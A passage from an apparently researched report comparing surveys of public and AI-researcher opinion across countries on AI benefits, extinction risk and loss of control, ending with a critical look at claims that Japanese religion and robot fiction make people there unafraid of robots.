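In China the figure was 9 per cent. The gap of 36 points between North America and East Asia is more than twice the range Deltapoll found on extinction. However, the World Risk Poll asked for an overall verdict, so people could have answered negatively only because they feared job losses. The poll also asked about machines that "can think", which need not be smarter than humans.

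People in regions with little fear of AI weren't always hopeful about it. According to Roupakia, only 36 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women in Southeast Asia told the World Risk Poll that AI would mostly help, compared with 42 and 35 per cent worldwide. Since only a small share expected harm in 2019, this suggests that many Southeast Asians were undecided.

Gallup repeated the survey in 2021 with 125,000 people in 121 countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39 per cent of people worldwide expected AI mostly to help and 28 per cent expected it mostly to harm. Distrust was greatest in low-income regions. More recently, Ipsos and other pollsters have found some of the greatest enthusiasm in developing countries. Opinion may have changed, but these newer polls also include fewer poor countries and often miss people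 who are offline.

Opinion also varied within countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 25 per cent of more religious Americans expected AI mostly to help, compared with 43 per cent of Americans for whom religion was not an important part of daily life. Both survey waves predate ChatGPT, and nervousness about AI rose sharply in many countries after its release, so they are better evidence of earlier opinion than of current opinion.

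### Students at two Chinese universities

The most detailed questions about extinction asked of people in China come from a survey of students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports answers collected in April 2024 from 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. Eighty per cent agreed that "AI will do more good than harm for society", and 7.5 per cent disagreed.

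The survey also asked how worried students were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race". Corvino and Li report that 17.3 per cent agreed that AI could pose such a threat, 63.7 per cent disagreed and 19 per cent were neutral or uncertain. They modelled the question on a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, in which 17 per cent thought extinction caused by AI "very likely" and another 27 per cent "somewhat likely". This suggests a gap of about 27 points between the students and the American adults, but the figure is rough because the published results mix worrying about a threat, agreeing that it is possible and calling it likely.

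The comparison is also between elite students and a whole adult population. Harvard students were about 30 points less likely than American voters to call the risk of extinction a global priority. If students at top universities are generally less concerned about extinction than other people, part of the apparent gap between China and America comes from comparing students with the general population.

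On another question the two countries looked alike. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked it last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023. Rankings are useful here because a tendency to agree with survey statements can't affect them. But they don't show how likely people think each cause is. Someone who finds the idea of extinction from AI ridiculous could rank it last, and so could someone who thinks it only slightly less likely than extinction from nuclear war.

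Where AI ranks also depends on what else is on the list. When Corvino and Li asked which risks from AI were most concerning, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes, with 27 per cent, and existential risk came second.

The students may have worried little partly because many did not expect AI to become more intelligent than humans. Only half agreed that it would one day do so, and 32.6 per cent disagreed. By comparison, Rethink Priorities estimated that 67 per cent of American adults thought this was at least moderately likely.

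Some students nevertheless probably lack the danger intuition. If 50 per cent expect AI to become more intelligent than humans and 63.7 per cent deny that it could threaten the human race, between 13.7 and 50 per cent must hold both views. Some of these students may think that smarter machines would be dangerous in principle but that people will keep them under control. Corvino and Li did not ask about this.

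The students seemed more worried than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives, though less worried about humanity. Forty-nine per cent said they worried little or not at all about effects on their daily lives, compared with 72 per cent of American adults in Rethink Priorities' survey, which used the same wording. Thirty-five per cent of the students also supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, though support was higher in American polls, at between 51 and 61 per cent.

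Most of the students (60.7 per cent) also disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. (The summary at the top of the article misprints this figure as 7 per cent.) At least two in five must therefore have expected AI to do more good than harm while doubting that it would be safe without such cooperation. Like the South Koreans in the Deltapoll survey, these students were optimistic about AI but believed that something could go badly wrong.

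### Translation and candour

Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally. English-speaking researchers use the phrase for AI that would change society as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. For the Chinese questionnaire, Corvino and Li used *qianyan rengong zhineng*, "frontier AI", a more familiar term in Chinese that they consider similar in meaning. But "frontier AI" can also mean the best systems available today. A student thinking of the chatbots of April 2024 would have less reason to worry than one imagining AI that transforms the economy. The substitution may have had little direct effect on answers to the question about the human race, because the English version of that question mentions only "machines with AI". It could still have influenced what students had in mind throughout the survey.

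Other terms cause similar trouble. When the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation in Beijing, asked Chinese students and scholars about the future of AI, it used the term *qiang rengong zhineng*, "strong AI", which covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. Seventy-six per cent thought strong AI could be achieved, but it is unclear how many of them were thinking of machines much smarter than people.

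Corvino and Li recruited students through online forums open only to members of each university and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan (roughly 40 cents to 3 dollars). To collect the money, students had to give their WeChat IDs, which identify them on China's main messaging app. This helped keep out bots and stopped people from answering twice, but it also gave students a reason to doubt that their answers were anonymous. Corvino and Li acknowledge that some students may have given the answers they thought the authorities would prefer.

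If many did, they probably exaggerated their optimism, since the government promotes AI. But fear of the authorities evidently didn't silence everyone. Among AI's risks, students ranked surveillance first most often, which is a more politically sensitive answer than "extinction" in a country with extensive state surveillance. It seems unlikely that students felt free to complain about surveillance but hid a widespread fear that machines would destroy humanity.

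### The same questions in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides a better comparison. It is mainly about attitudes to military AI, but its questionnaire also covered AI's general benefits and risks. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries, including China and Taiwan, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7, so 4 is the midpoint.

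The table gives average agreement with three of the statements: that AI would bring significant economic expansion to the respondent's country, that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over more decisions, and that "unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity".

| Country | Economic expansion | Losing control over our lives | Existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|
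| France | 4.29 | 5.31 | 5.65 |
| United Kingdom | 4.51 | 5.34 | 5.60 |
| United States | 4.68 | 5.27 | 5.59 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.74 | 5.54 |
| Spain | 4.76 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| Taiwan | 5.23 | 5.11 | 5.33 |
| Germany | 4.44 | 5.05 | 5.03 |
| China | 5.36 | 4.20 | 4.89 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 5.12 | 4.85 |

The gap between China and the United States persists on questions closer to extinction. Chinese respondents scored 0.68 points higher than Americans on economic expansion, 0.70 points lower on existential threats, and more than a point lower on losing control over our lives. This last statement differs somewhat from what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control, because a person can lose control over their life to loan software that works exactly as the bank intends.

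A gap of 0.70 points is moderate compared with the differences among people in the same country, at a little under half the standard deviation of individual answers. If the answers in each country followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese respondent would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen American about 38 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two countries were identical.

The gap is not between Asia and the West, though. Italians were as doubtful about existential threats as the Chinese. The Taiwanese expected nearly as much economic benefit as the Chinese did, but answered questions about risk much more like Europeans. Translation can't easily explain this difference between Taiwan and China, because the statement about existential threats has almost the same wording in the two Chinese versions.

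Translation may explain more of the differences elsewhere. The original German statement is that uncontrolled AI development "will" be an existential threat, whereas the English one is that it "could" be. Germans had to accept a stronger claim to agree, which probably lowered their score. The Italian and Chinese versions refer to threats to human survival, which is more definite than the English "existential threats". Jungherr and colleagues tested whether their questions about military AI worked the same way across countries, and they advise readers to treat even those national averages as approximate. They report no such test for the questions about general risks.

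Average agreement was above the midpoint in all nine countries. In China, people agreed more with the statement about existential threats than with statements about job losses, the manipulation of voters or losing control over their lives. This seems to conflict with the survey of students, most of whom denied that AI could threaten the human race. The surveys reached different people nearly two years apart, but the word "unchecked" may matter as much. The Chinese version refers to AI development that is not under control, and a person may agree that uncontrolled AI would be dangerous while feeling sure that somebody will control it.

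This question comes closer to the danger intuition than one about whether AI will cause extinction, because it is conditional. But the condition is a lack of control, not the existence of agents much smarter than humans. Someone could agree because they think unchecked development of weaker AI might help terrorists build biological weapons, and still find the idea of machines overpowering humanity absurd.

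### Loss of control and superintelligence in recent polls

In June 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, India, Nigeria and the United States, but not China. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of respondents put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. It ranked ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

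These answers show that the fear is familiar well beyond the AI industry, but not how it varies between countries. Zhang and Johnson's national results are about general sentiment. Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most hopeful that AI would improve society, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative. Fear of losing control might follow the same pattern. Or it might be as common in Nigeria as in Canada, and Nigerians might just expect larger benefits as well.

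Polls that name superintelligence rarely allow comparisons between countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a catalogue of 1,785 survey questions, groups similar questions from different polls. Its groups on general feelings about AI and on the balance of risks and benefits contain 285 questions and cover up to 37 countries. The groups on catastrophic risk and on superintelligence and loss of control contain 25 questions from ten countries. All five questions about banning superintelligence come from one country, as do the three about how likely superintelligence or human-level AI is.

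This shortage matters because small changes in wording can have large effects on survey results. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they ask and when. Their review draws mainly on research from the United States and the United Kingdom. With so few international questions about smarter-than-human AI, researchers can rarely check whether a surprising national result comes from the country or from the wording.

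### AI researchers in different regions

AI researchers have probably thought more about smarter-than-human machines than the public has, and some evidence suggests that researchers in China share the students' scepticism. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether AI systems that improve AI could set off a runaway increase in intelligence. Participants who knew China's research community said that scepticism about this was widespread there. A Chinese professor described the country's AI companies as "very application oriented" and not interested in AI taking over the world. The paper describes its international evidence as limited and speculative.

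The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. In October 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 10 per cent among those who had taken their first degree in Asia and 5 per cent among those from North America or Europe. The Asian group was also slightly more optimistic about the overall effects of advanced AI, so high hopes accompanied a higher estimate of catastrophe, as they had in South Korea.

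The difference between 5 and 10 per cent may be smaller than it looks. People tend to estimate small chances in round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few respondents change their answers. Only 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Where researchers studied is also an imperfect guide to their culture, since many with Asian degrees now live elsewhere. Even so, there is no sign here that Asian researchers find extinction especially absurd.

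Researchers educated in Asia expect advanced AI sooner than other researchers do. In a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers with Asian first degrees expected machines to outperform humans at every task within about 30 years, and North Americans within 74. In 2023, Asian-educated researchers still gave an earlier date than everyone else, but the difference had shrunk to 11 years.

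That forecast alone could account for their higher estimate of extinction. Suppose researchers in both groups believe that machines much smarter than humans, if built, would have a 12.5 per cent chance of causing extinction. If one group thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody will build them and the other thinks there is a 40 per cent chance, their estimates of extinction will be 10 and 5 per cent, even though they agree about how dangerous such machines would be.

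## Studies that test why countries differ

Polls show that people in different countries feel differently about AI, but they seldom show why. Researchers have mainly considered four explanations: people's economic prospects, their trust in government, their familiarity with AI, and their ideas of what a mind or an agent is. Not all of these bear on whether people think AI is dangerous, since people can think so and still be hopeful about it.

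### What each explanation predicts

If economic prospects explain the differences, people should be most enthusiastic about AI where they expect it to make them better off, perhaps in poorer countries that are growing fast. This explanation predicts differences in hope about AI more than differences in fear of it.

If trust in government explains why countries differ, people should worry less about AI wherever they believe officials will control it, whether the country is rich or poor. That trust need not change what they think dangerous machines would do if nobody controlled them.

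Familiarity with AI could reduce or increase fear of it. The usual prediction is that fear fades with use, but someone who uses AI every day also sees more of its mistakes.

The explanation based on ideas of mind uses a distinction from cultural psychology between independent and interdependent models of the self. People with an independent model see themselves as separate from their surroundings and as acting on them, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as part of their surroundings and adjust to them. Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela (2024), in *AI and Culture*, suggest that individualists may be more prone to regard AI as something outside the self that infringes on their autonomy. If so, Americans and Germans should want to keep AI under close control, and Chinese people should mind less if it acts on its own. Of the explanations, this one is the most closely related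 to the intuition that AI is dangerous, because it concerns how people picture another agent that has power over them.

### Income, trust and familiarity

In its 2025 poll, Ipsos found that excitement about AI products tended to be highest in countries where most people thought AI would benefit their economy, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. Ipsos says only that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". That caution is justified, because people who are excited about AI for some other reason will probably also say that it will help the economy. The link may therefore show little more than that people answer consistently.

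National income avoids this problem, since it doesn't come from the respondents. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that in Ipsos polling, respondents in every country with a GDP per person below $36,000 (roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, after adjusting for local prices) expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The most cautious respondents were in richer countries, including the United States, Switzerland and Norway. NIM's *Global Technology Climate* describes a similar pattern for optimism about technology in general, and the pattern remained after controlling for age and education. People in rich countries may therefore be less hopeful for reasons that have little to do with AI in particular.

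Singapore is an exception because it is both rich and strongly optimistic about AI, and trust in government may be the reason. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 81 per cent of Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54 per cent across countries and 31 per cent in the United States, the lowest figure. But people can trust their government to regulate AI and still be nervous about it. Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly* reports that 66 per cent of Indians in the 2025 Ipsos poll were nervous about AI, while 65 per cent trusted the government to regulate it.

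Evidence about individuals is stronger for AI that governments run. Surapraseart's 2024 study in Thailand, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that people's trust in government AI depended largely on their trust in the government. The finding doesn't show that trust in government makes people calmer about AI that private companies build.

Within a country, the people who have heard most about AI are often the most enthusiastic about it. This pattern seems to reverse between countries. Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries had generally heard more about AI, and those countries tend to be less enthusiastic. Familiarity may still make individuals more enthusiastic, but something else must outweigh it when whole countries are compared.

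### What 20 or 30 countries can establish

Income shows the same reversal. *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,015 students from 48 countries at one international university in Japan. It asked about AI that helps hire and manage employees, including systems that read people's emotions. Students with higher incomes viewed it more favourably, but so did students from less developed regions such as Africa and Central Asia. Concluding from the regional pattern alone that poorer individuals like this kind of AI more would be a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

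Another difficulty is that national characteristics tend to occur together. *WEIRD Institutions and Consumers Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 31 Countries* finds less positive views of AI in countries that are richer, better educated, more democratic and more Western. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), which covers 47 countries, also finds less positive attitudes to AI in more democratic ones. Norway has all four characteristics, so we can't tell from its caution which of them matters. Democracy might affect how candidly people answer pollsters rather than what they think of AI.

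Statistical methods can separate such causes only if enough countries have one characteristic without the others, and a sample of 30 countries includes few like Singapore that do. The countries are also not independent of one another. Canadians and Americans watch many of the same films and read much of the same news, so Canada and the United States provide less evidence than two unconnected countries would.

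Small numbers also hide real patterns. As a rule of thumb, a correlation across n countries is statistically significant only if it is larger than

2 / √n.

To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must be at least about 0.45 in a study of 20 countries and 0.37 in a study of 30. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) If the true correlation between national income and fear of AI were 0.4, a study of 20 countries would miss it more often than not. Comparisons of this size can reveal strong patterns and can show, as Singapore does, that no single cause explains everything. They can't rule out weaker causes or establish that any factor they identify produced the attitudes.

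### Fear of AI in six occupations

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, tests a psychological mechanism that might explain why countries differ. It appeared in *American Psychologist*, online in 2024 and in print in 2026. The researchers surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, matching each sample to the national population by age and gender. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

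Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. India and the United States differ greatly in income and in trust in government, and one is Asian and the other Western, so the high fear in both is hard to explain by any one of these factors alone. The countries agreed more about which jobs were frightening for AI to do. AI judges were the most or second most frightening in all 20 countries, and AI journalists the least or second least frightening in 17.

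Even if nationality made no difference, 20 samples of 500 people would have slightly different averages by chance. To measure this chance variation, Dong and colleagues built 20 "synthetic countries", each from 500 answers drawn at random from all respondents. Depending on the occupation, the variance in average fear was 1.0 to 4.2 between the synthetic countries and 13.2 to 37.1 between the real ones. Real countries therefore typically lay about 4 to 6 points from the overall average (the square root of the variance), and synthetic ones about 1 to 2.

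The differences between countries are therefore too large to be due to chance, but they are small compared with the differences between people. The variance of an average of 500 answers is the variance of single answers divided by 500, so synthetic variances of around 2 imply that single answers had a variance of around 1,000, or a standard deviation of just over 30 points. On these figures, the country a person lives in accounts for only about 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in fear.

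Some of that may not be fear at all, since the comparison with synthetic countries rules out luck but not response styles.

To explain the differences, Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human qualities the job needs. Respondents rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good holder of each job should be. They then rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have each trait. A respondent who thinks a judge needs a fairness of 90, and that AI could reach 70, has found a mismatch. One who thinks AI could reach 95 has found a match. Counting the matches gives a score from 0 to 8 for each job, and the model is

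fear = a + b × matches,

where a can differ between countries and between people. As predicted, b was negative, with each extra match going with about one point less fear. But matches explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in individual answers.

When Dong and colleagues analysed national averages instead, matches explained 40 per cent. Both figures can be right, because averaging 500 people's fears cancels out the personal reasons that make individuals differ.

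The 40 per cent, however, is the share of variation the model explains across 120 averages, one for each job in each country. That variation includes differences between jobs that are much the same everywhere. When Dong and colleagues let each occupation have its own baseline of fear, the share fell to 15 per cent. The model also gives each country its own baseline, so it relies largely on comparisons between jobs within a country. It is therefore better at explaining why people fear AI judges more than AI journalists than at explaining why Indians are more afraid than the Japanese.

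People's views of what AI could become did not predict fear on their own, either for individuals or for countries, even though countries differed widely in how much potential people saw in AI, often more than they differed in fear. These results do not support a simple version of the explanation from ideas of mind, in which people who credit machines with more human qualities are either more or less afraid of them.

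The model also failed in China, Japan and Turkey, the three countries with the least fear. People there were no less afraid of AI in jobs where they thought it had more of the necessary traits. Dong and colleagues decline to speculate about why, because a test in 20 countries will produce a few exceptions by chance and each country contributed only six jobs. They do suggest that the match between AI's traits and the job's requirements may matter less where people already have little fear. The model does not explain why fear is low in China and Japan.

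Dong and colleagues also found no significant correlation, for any occupation, between a country's average fear and its GDP, religiosity, rule of law, progress in AI, or scores on several measures of culture. The cultural measures included the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. With only 20 countries, the study could have missed moderate relationships, but probably not very strong ones. The GDP result needn't contradict the finding that people in poorer countries are more optimistic, because Dong and colleagues asked about fear, not hope. Income may affect how much people expect to gain from AI without much affecting how much they fear it.

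They also asked respondents to guess how afraid most other people in their country were. People who were more afraid gave higher guesses, with correlations from 0.49 in South Africa to 0.74 in China. In two of the countries, paying people for accurate guesses didn't noticeably help. This may partly explain why people on both sides of the dispute over AI danger assume their own reaction is common sense.

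### Connection and control

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested ideas of the self more directly. In a pilot study, they showed people pictures in which arrows of different sizes ran between a person and the environment. Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to want the environment to influence the person. The main study compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each read about one future use of AI, such as managing a home or protecting wildlife, and described their ideal AI.

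| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of feeling connected to AI (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for AI with "capacities to influence" (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The last column shows how much of the variation in answers comes from differences between the three groups. The last row combines nine choices between a passive AI and a more active one. For example, 76 per cent of Chinese respondents wanted AI to have autonomy, compared with 28 per cent of European Americans. About half of the Chinese respondents wanted AI to set the terms on which it deals with people, compared with a fifth of European Americans.

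These differences are large, but the smallest was in how important respondents thought it was to have control over AI, which is the measure closest to worry about losing control of it. Chinese respondents wanted much more connection with AI than European Americans did but only somewhat less control, and they still rated control well above the midpoint of the scale.

Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the results. The Chinese respondents reported the least, but the differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for familiarity, age, gender and income. People who were more familiar with AI rated both control and connection as slightly more important. Other differences between the samples may matter more. The Chinese respondents were all recruited in Beijing, though they came from various regions, and a third of the original Chinese sample failed the attention checks, compared with about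 a tenth of the European Americans. African Americans were close to European Americans on control but fell between the other two groups on connection, so views can vary considerably within one country.

*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) analyzed about a million social media discussions rather than survey responses. It found that Chinese users generally expressed positive emotions about conversational AI, while American users were ambivalent. In both countries, seeing these systems as warm was a key driver of positive emotion. Chinese and American users may therefore respond similarly to machines they see as warm, but differ in how warm they think machines are.

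### Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to rate things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15, drawn at random from a list of 71. On a scale from −100 to +100, the averages were as follows.

| | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +12 | +22 |
| Risk | +4 | +18 |
| Benefit | +22 | +7 |
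| Overall value | +20 | −12 |

The difference in likelihood was not statistically significant, but the others were. The differences in risk and benefit were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the difference in overall value was a little over half. Germans were more negative even though they scored higher on readiness to use new technology, which is more evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people more enthusiastic.

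Brauner and colleagues also calculated how much people's ratings of risk and benefit each contributed to their judgement of value. In the German sample, benefit had about twice the weight of risk (0.72 against 0.34). In the Chinese sample, the weights were nearly equal (0.48 and 0.46). The Chinese respondents evidently took risks into account, but they were more optimistic because they saw fewer of them. They also gave higher overall ratings than Germans did to developments with the same risk and benefit ratings. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in the Chinese government might explain these higher overall ratings, but they did not measure trust.

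The researchers recruited people through friends, colleagues and family, so both samples were small and highly educated, and may not represent either country. They cite a comparison by Sindermann and colleagues (2022) that also found more acceptance of AI in China than in Germany, but no clear difference in fear. They also cite a 20-country survey by S. Wang (2025), in which age, gender and education accounted for most of the explained differences in attitudes, even though the survey included Hofstede's cultural dimensions.

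### An AI doctor and an AI out of control

A patient may fear that an AI doctor will be cold or careless without thinking that it could escape human control or threaten anyone outside the hospital.

The same fact can reduce one fear and increase the other. In the model that Dong and colleagues tested, people become less afraid as AI comes closer to having the intelligence, competence and determination that a job requires. To someone with the danger intuition, those same traits would make an AI hard to stop. Progress in AI could therefore reassure people about AI doctors while giving them more reason to worry about humanity. Similarly, most of the Chinese respondents in Ge and colleagues' study wanted a household AI to have some autonomy, but this implies little about whether a superhuman agent with autonomy would be safe.

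Brauner and colleagues asked about AI that "can no longer be controlled by humans" and AI that "destroys humanity". German participants rated loss of control as more likely than Chinese participants did (0 against −37), but rated the destruction of humanity as less likely (−54 against −19). Only about a dozen people in each country rated each statement, which is far too few to rely on. The Germans also gave the destruction of humanity an average personal risk of −21, on the safe side of neutral, even though the researchers asked them to suppose it had happened. Some may have taken "risk" to mean likelihood, or found the idea too absurd to rate seriously.

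## Japan's friendly robots as a cultural explanation

Japan was one of the three least fearful countries in Dong and colleagues' study of AI in six occupations, and their model could not explain why. Journalists, roboticists and some scholars have long argued that Japanese religion and comics taught people to think of robots as friends. If they are right, the intuition that AI is dangerous may come in large part from Western religion and films, and people who grew up with other stories would have less reason to find it obvious.

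### The standard account

Different writers stress different parts of this explanation. Together they make an argument with three steps:

1. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, and Japanese Buddhism allow spirits to live in objects, so the Japanese do not draw a sharp line between living things and machines.
2. After the Second World War, Japanese comics and television made robots into helpers and heroes, while Western stories kept making them into monsters and rebels.
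3. The Japanese therefore find intelligent machines unthreatening, whereas Westerners fear them.

In a passage on the religious background from *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988), reprinted by New Savanna (2022), Frederik Schodt explains that in Shinto even mountains, trees and rocks can have a *kami*, or indwelling spirit, and that samurai swords and carpenters' tools have souls. Kitano gives modern examples in *'Rinri'* (2006). People take broken tools to a temple or shrine for a ritual burning instead of throwing them away, and at New Year some take their cars to a shrine to pray for no accidents. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for its safety and for the success of the industry.

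Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the boldest version of the claim in 2006. He wrote that the "sanctity" of robots "makes them natural partners to human beings" (quoted by Gygi in *Robot Companions*). Frédéric Kaplan's 2004 version relies less on spirits. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) summarizes his view that Westerners use machines to explain themselves, as when they compare the heart to a pump, so every new thing a machine can do takes away something people had considered uniquely human. In Kaplan's account, the Japanese separate the natural from the artificial less strictly, so they can see building a humanlike machine as a way to discover the natural laws behind humanity.

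The best-known fictional robot in Japan is Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka began in the early 1950s. He has human emotions and fights crime and injustice. Doraemon, another Japanese example, is a robot cat who looks after a hapless schoolboy. The usual Western examples are Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the film *The Terminator* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921). The play introduced the word "robot", and its robots kill almost everyone. Joi Ito popularised the contrast between Japanese and Western robots in MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, which mentions that the city of Niiza has registered Astro Boy as a resident.

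### From spirits to safety

The religious part of the explanation assumes that people in Japan believe in Shinto animism, the idea that objects can have spirits, or are at least still influenced by it. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) report that Japanese robotics researchers often cited this animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it personally. The anthropologist Gygi calls the idea of Japanese "techno-animism" a belief about what other people believe.

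Gygi also doubts that Shinto is as old as it sounds. Historians know very little about its early form, and the popular picture of it as a peaceful nature religion in which all beings are equal comes largely from a group of Japanese intellectuals who wrote between the 1970s and the 1990s. Some of the evidence from modern robots is also weak. Geraci himself reports that factories widely held ceremonies to consecrate new robots in the early 1980s, but dropped them as robots became common. Several scholars cite a robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama as an example of Shinto influence, but the magazine article that made it famous called it a "Buddhist Monk Machine". The people behind it told a journalist that the robot never forgot an anniversary and performed the service for free.

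MacDorman and colleagues accept that few Japanese today take Shinto or Buddhism literally, but argue that both religions shaped how the country thought about technology as it modernised. They point out that neither religion resisted modern science or gave humans a unique place in creation that a humanlike machine might seem to threaten. This is plausible, but it would only explain why the Japanese are not offended by such machines, not whether they consider them dangerous. A devout Christian might think that building a humanoid robot usurps God's role and still be sure that it could never harm anyone.

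Even people who sincerely believe that machines have spirits could see them as dangerous, because spirits can be hostile. Gygi cites a study of Japan's earliest written records which suggests that people had a violent relationship with the gods before they learned to live with them in peace. In the medieval tale *Tsukumogami-ki*, discarded household tools turn into demons and take revenge. People who think that machines can have wills of their own might even find it easier to accept the intuition that AI is dangerous, since many who dismiss it do so because they see a machine as a tool that wants nothing.

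### How government and industry promoted robots

In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Šabanović (2014) studies how Japanese roboticists use the idea of culture in their work. In 2005 she spent four months at a national research institute and visited 16 other laboratories, where she interviewed 25 researchers. That year more than 22 million people visited the World Expo in Aichi, where about a hundred kinds of robot cleaned, gave directions and looked after children. The industry ministry wanted "partner robots" for the general public to become a major growth industry. Two organisations wrote safety rules for the event so that no accident would "hinder a healthy penetration of robots into human lives". Kitano reports that the ministry expected the robot market to reach as much as 6.2 trillion yen by 2025.

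*Karakuri*, mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867), stood at the entrance to the Expo's robot pavilion, and the organisers presented them as ancestors of modern robots. But according to historians whom Šabanović cites, the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity, and people revived interest in them in the 1960s to answer the charge that Japan merely copied foreign technology. In the 1930s, popular Japanese pictures had shown threatening robots arriving from abroad. Šabanović calls the link between the dolls and robots an "invented tradition", the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term for a recent practice presented as ancient.

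Roboticists have also helped to spread the account. Takanishi, who builds humanoid robots at Waseda University, traces Japan's robots to *karakuri*, comics, religion and even a distinctively Japanese way of using the brain. Engineers at the institute Šabanović studied taught a humanoid called HRP-2 a folk dance, partly to preserve the dance. The government supported such projects, hoping that links with familiar traditions would make people more willing to accept new technology.

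The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson criticises the social aims behind these plans, arguing that they use new technology to preserve conservative values, including traditional gender roles. She also argues that robots appeal to some planners as an alternative to immigrant workers. One roboticist similarly told Šabanović that Japan uses robots successfully partly because bringing in people of other nationalities "makes people nervous". But Robertson also names Shinto "first and foremost" among the reasons why most Japanese see robots as benign, in a passage that Gygi quotes and criticises.

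An invented tradition can still change how people feel, so many Japanese may have come to like robots if ministries and companies have spent decades presenting them as friends. The cause would then be recent industrial policy rather than ancient religion, and another government could produce the same feelings within a generation. The campaign also makes surveys harder to interpret. MacDorman and colleagues warn that people who are unsure of their own attitudes may repeat whatever explanation is popular, and the Japanese have often heard that they love robots.

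### Stories that do not fit

Tezuka's robots do not always get on with humans. In his comic *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial being called Michi discovers that it is not human and leads the city's robots in a revolt. Astro Boy's creator, Dr Tenma, builds him to replace a dead son, then rejects him and sells him to a circus. In "The Blue Knight", a later *Astro Boy* story, robots whom humans have mistreated fight for a country of their own. The plot resembles that of *R.U.R.*, although Tezuka gives readers more reason to sympathise with the robots.

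Humans control several of Japan's other famous robots. In a comic that began in 1956, a boy detective operates the giant Ironman by remote control. Gundam and Mazinger Z have human pilots inside them. These stories may have taught children to admire powerful machines, but children could learn little from them about whether it would be safe to live alongside machines that act on their own.

The West has also produced many friendly robots, including R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, Rosie the housekeeper in *The Jetsons* and the heroes of *Short Circuit* and *Bicentennial Man*. Kitano contrasts Japan's affection for robots with the robots of Čapek and Isaac Asimov. But Asimov's robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people, and he invented them partly because he was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers.

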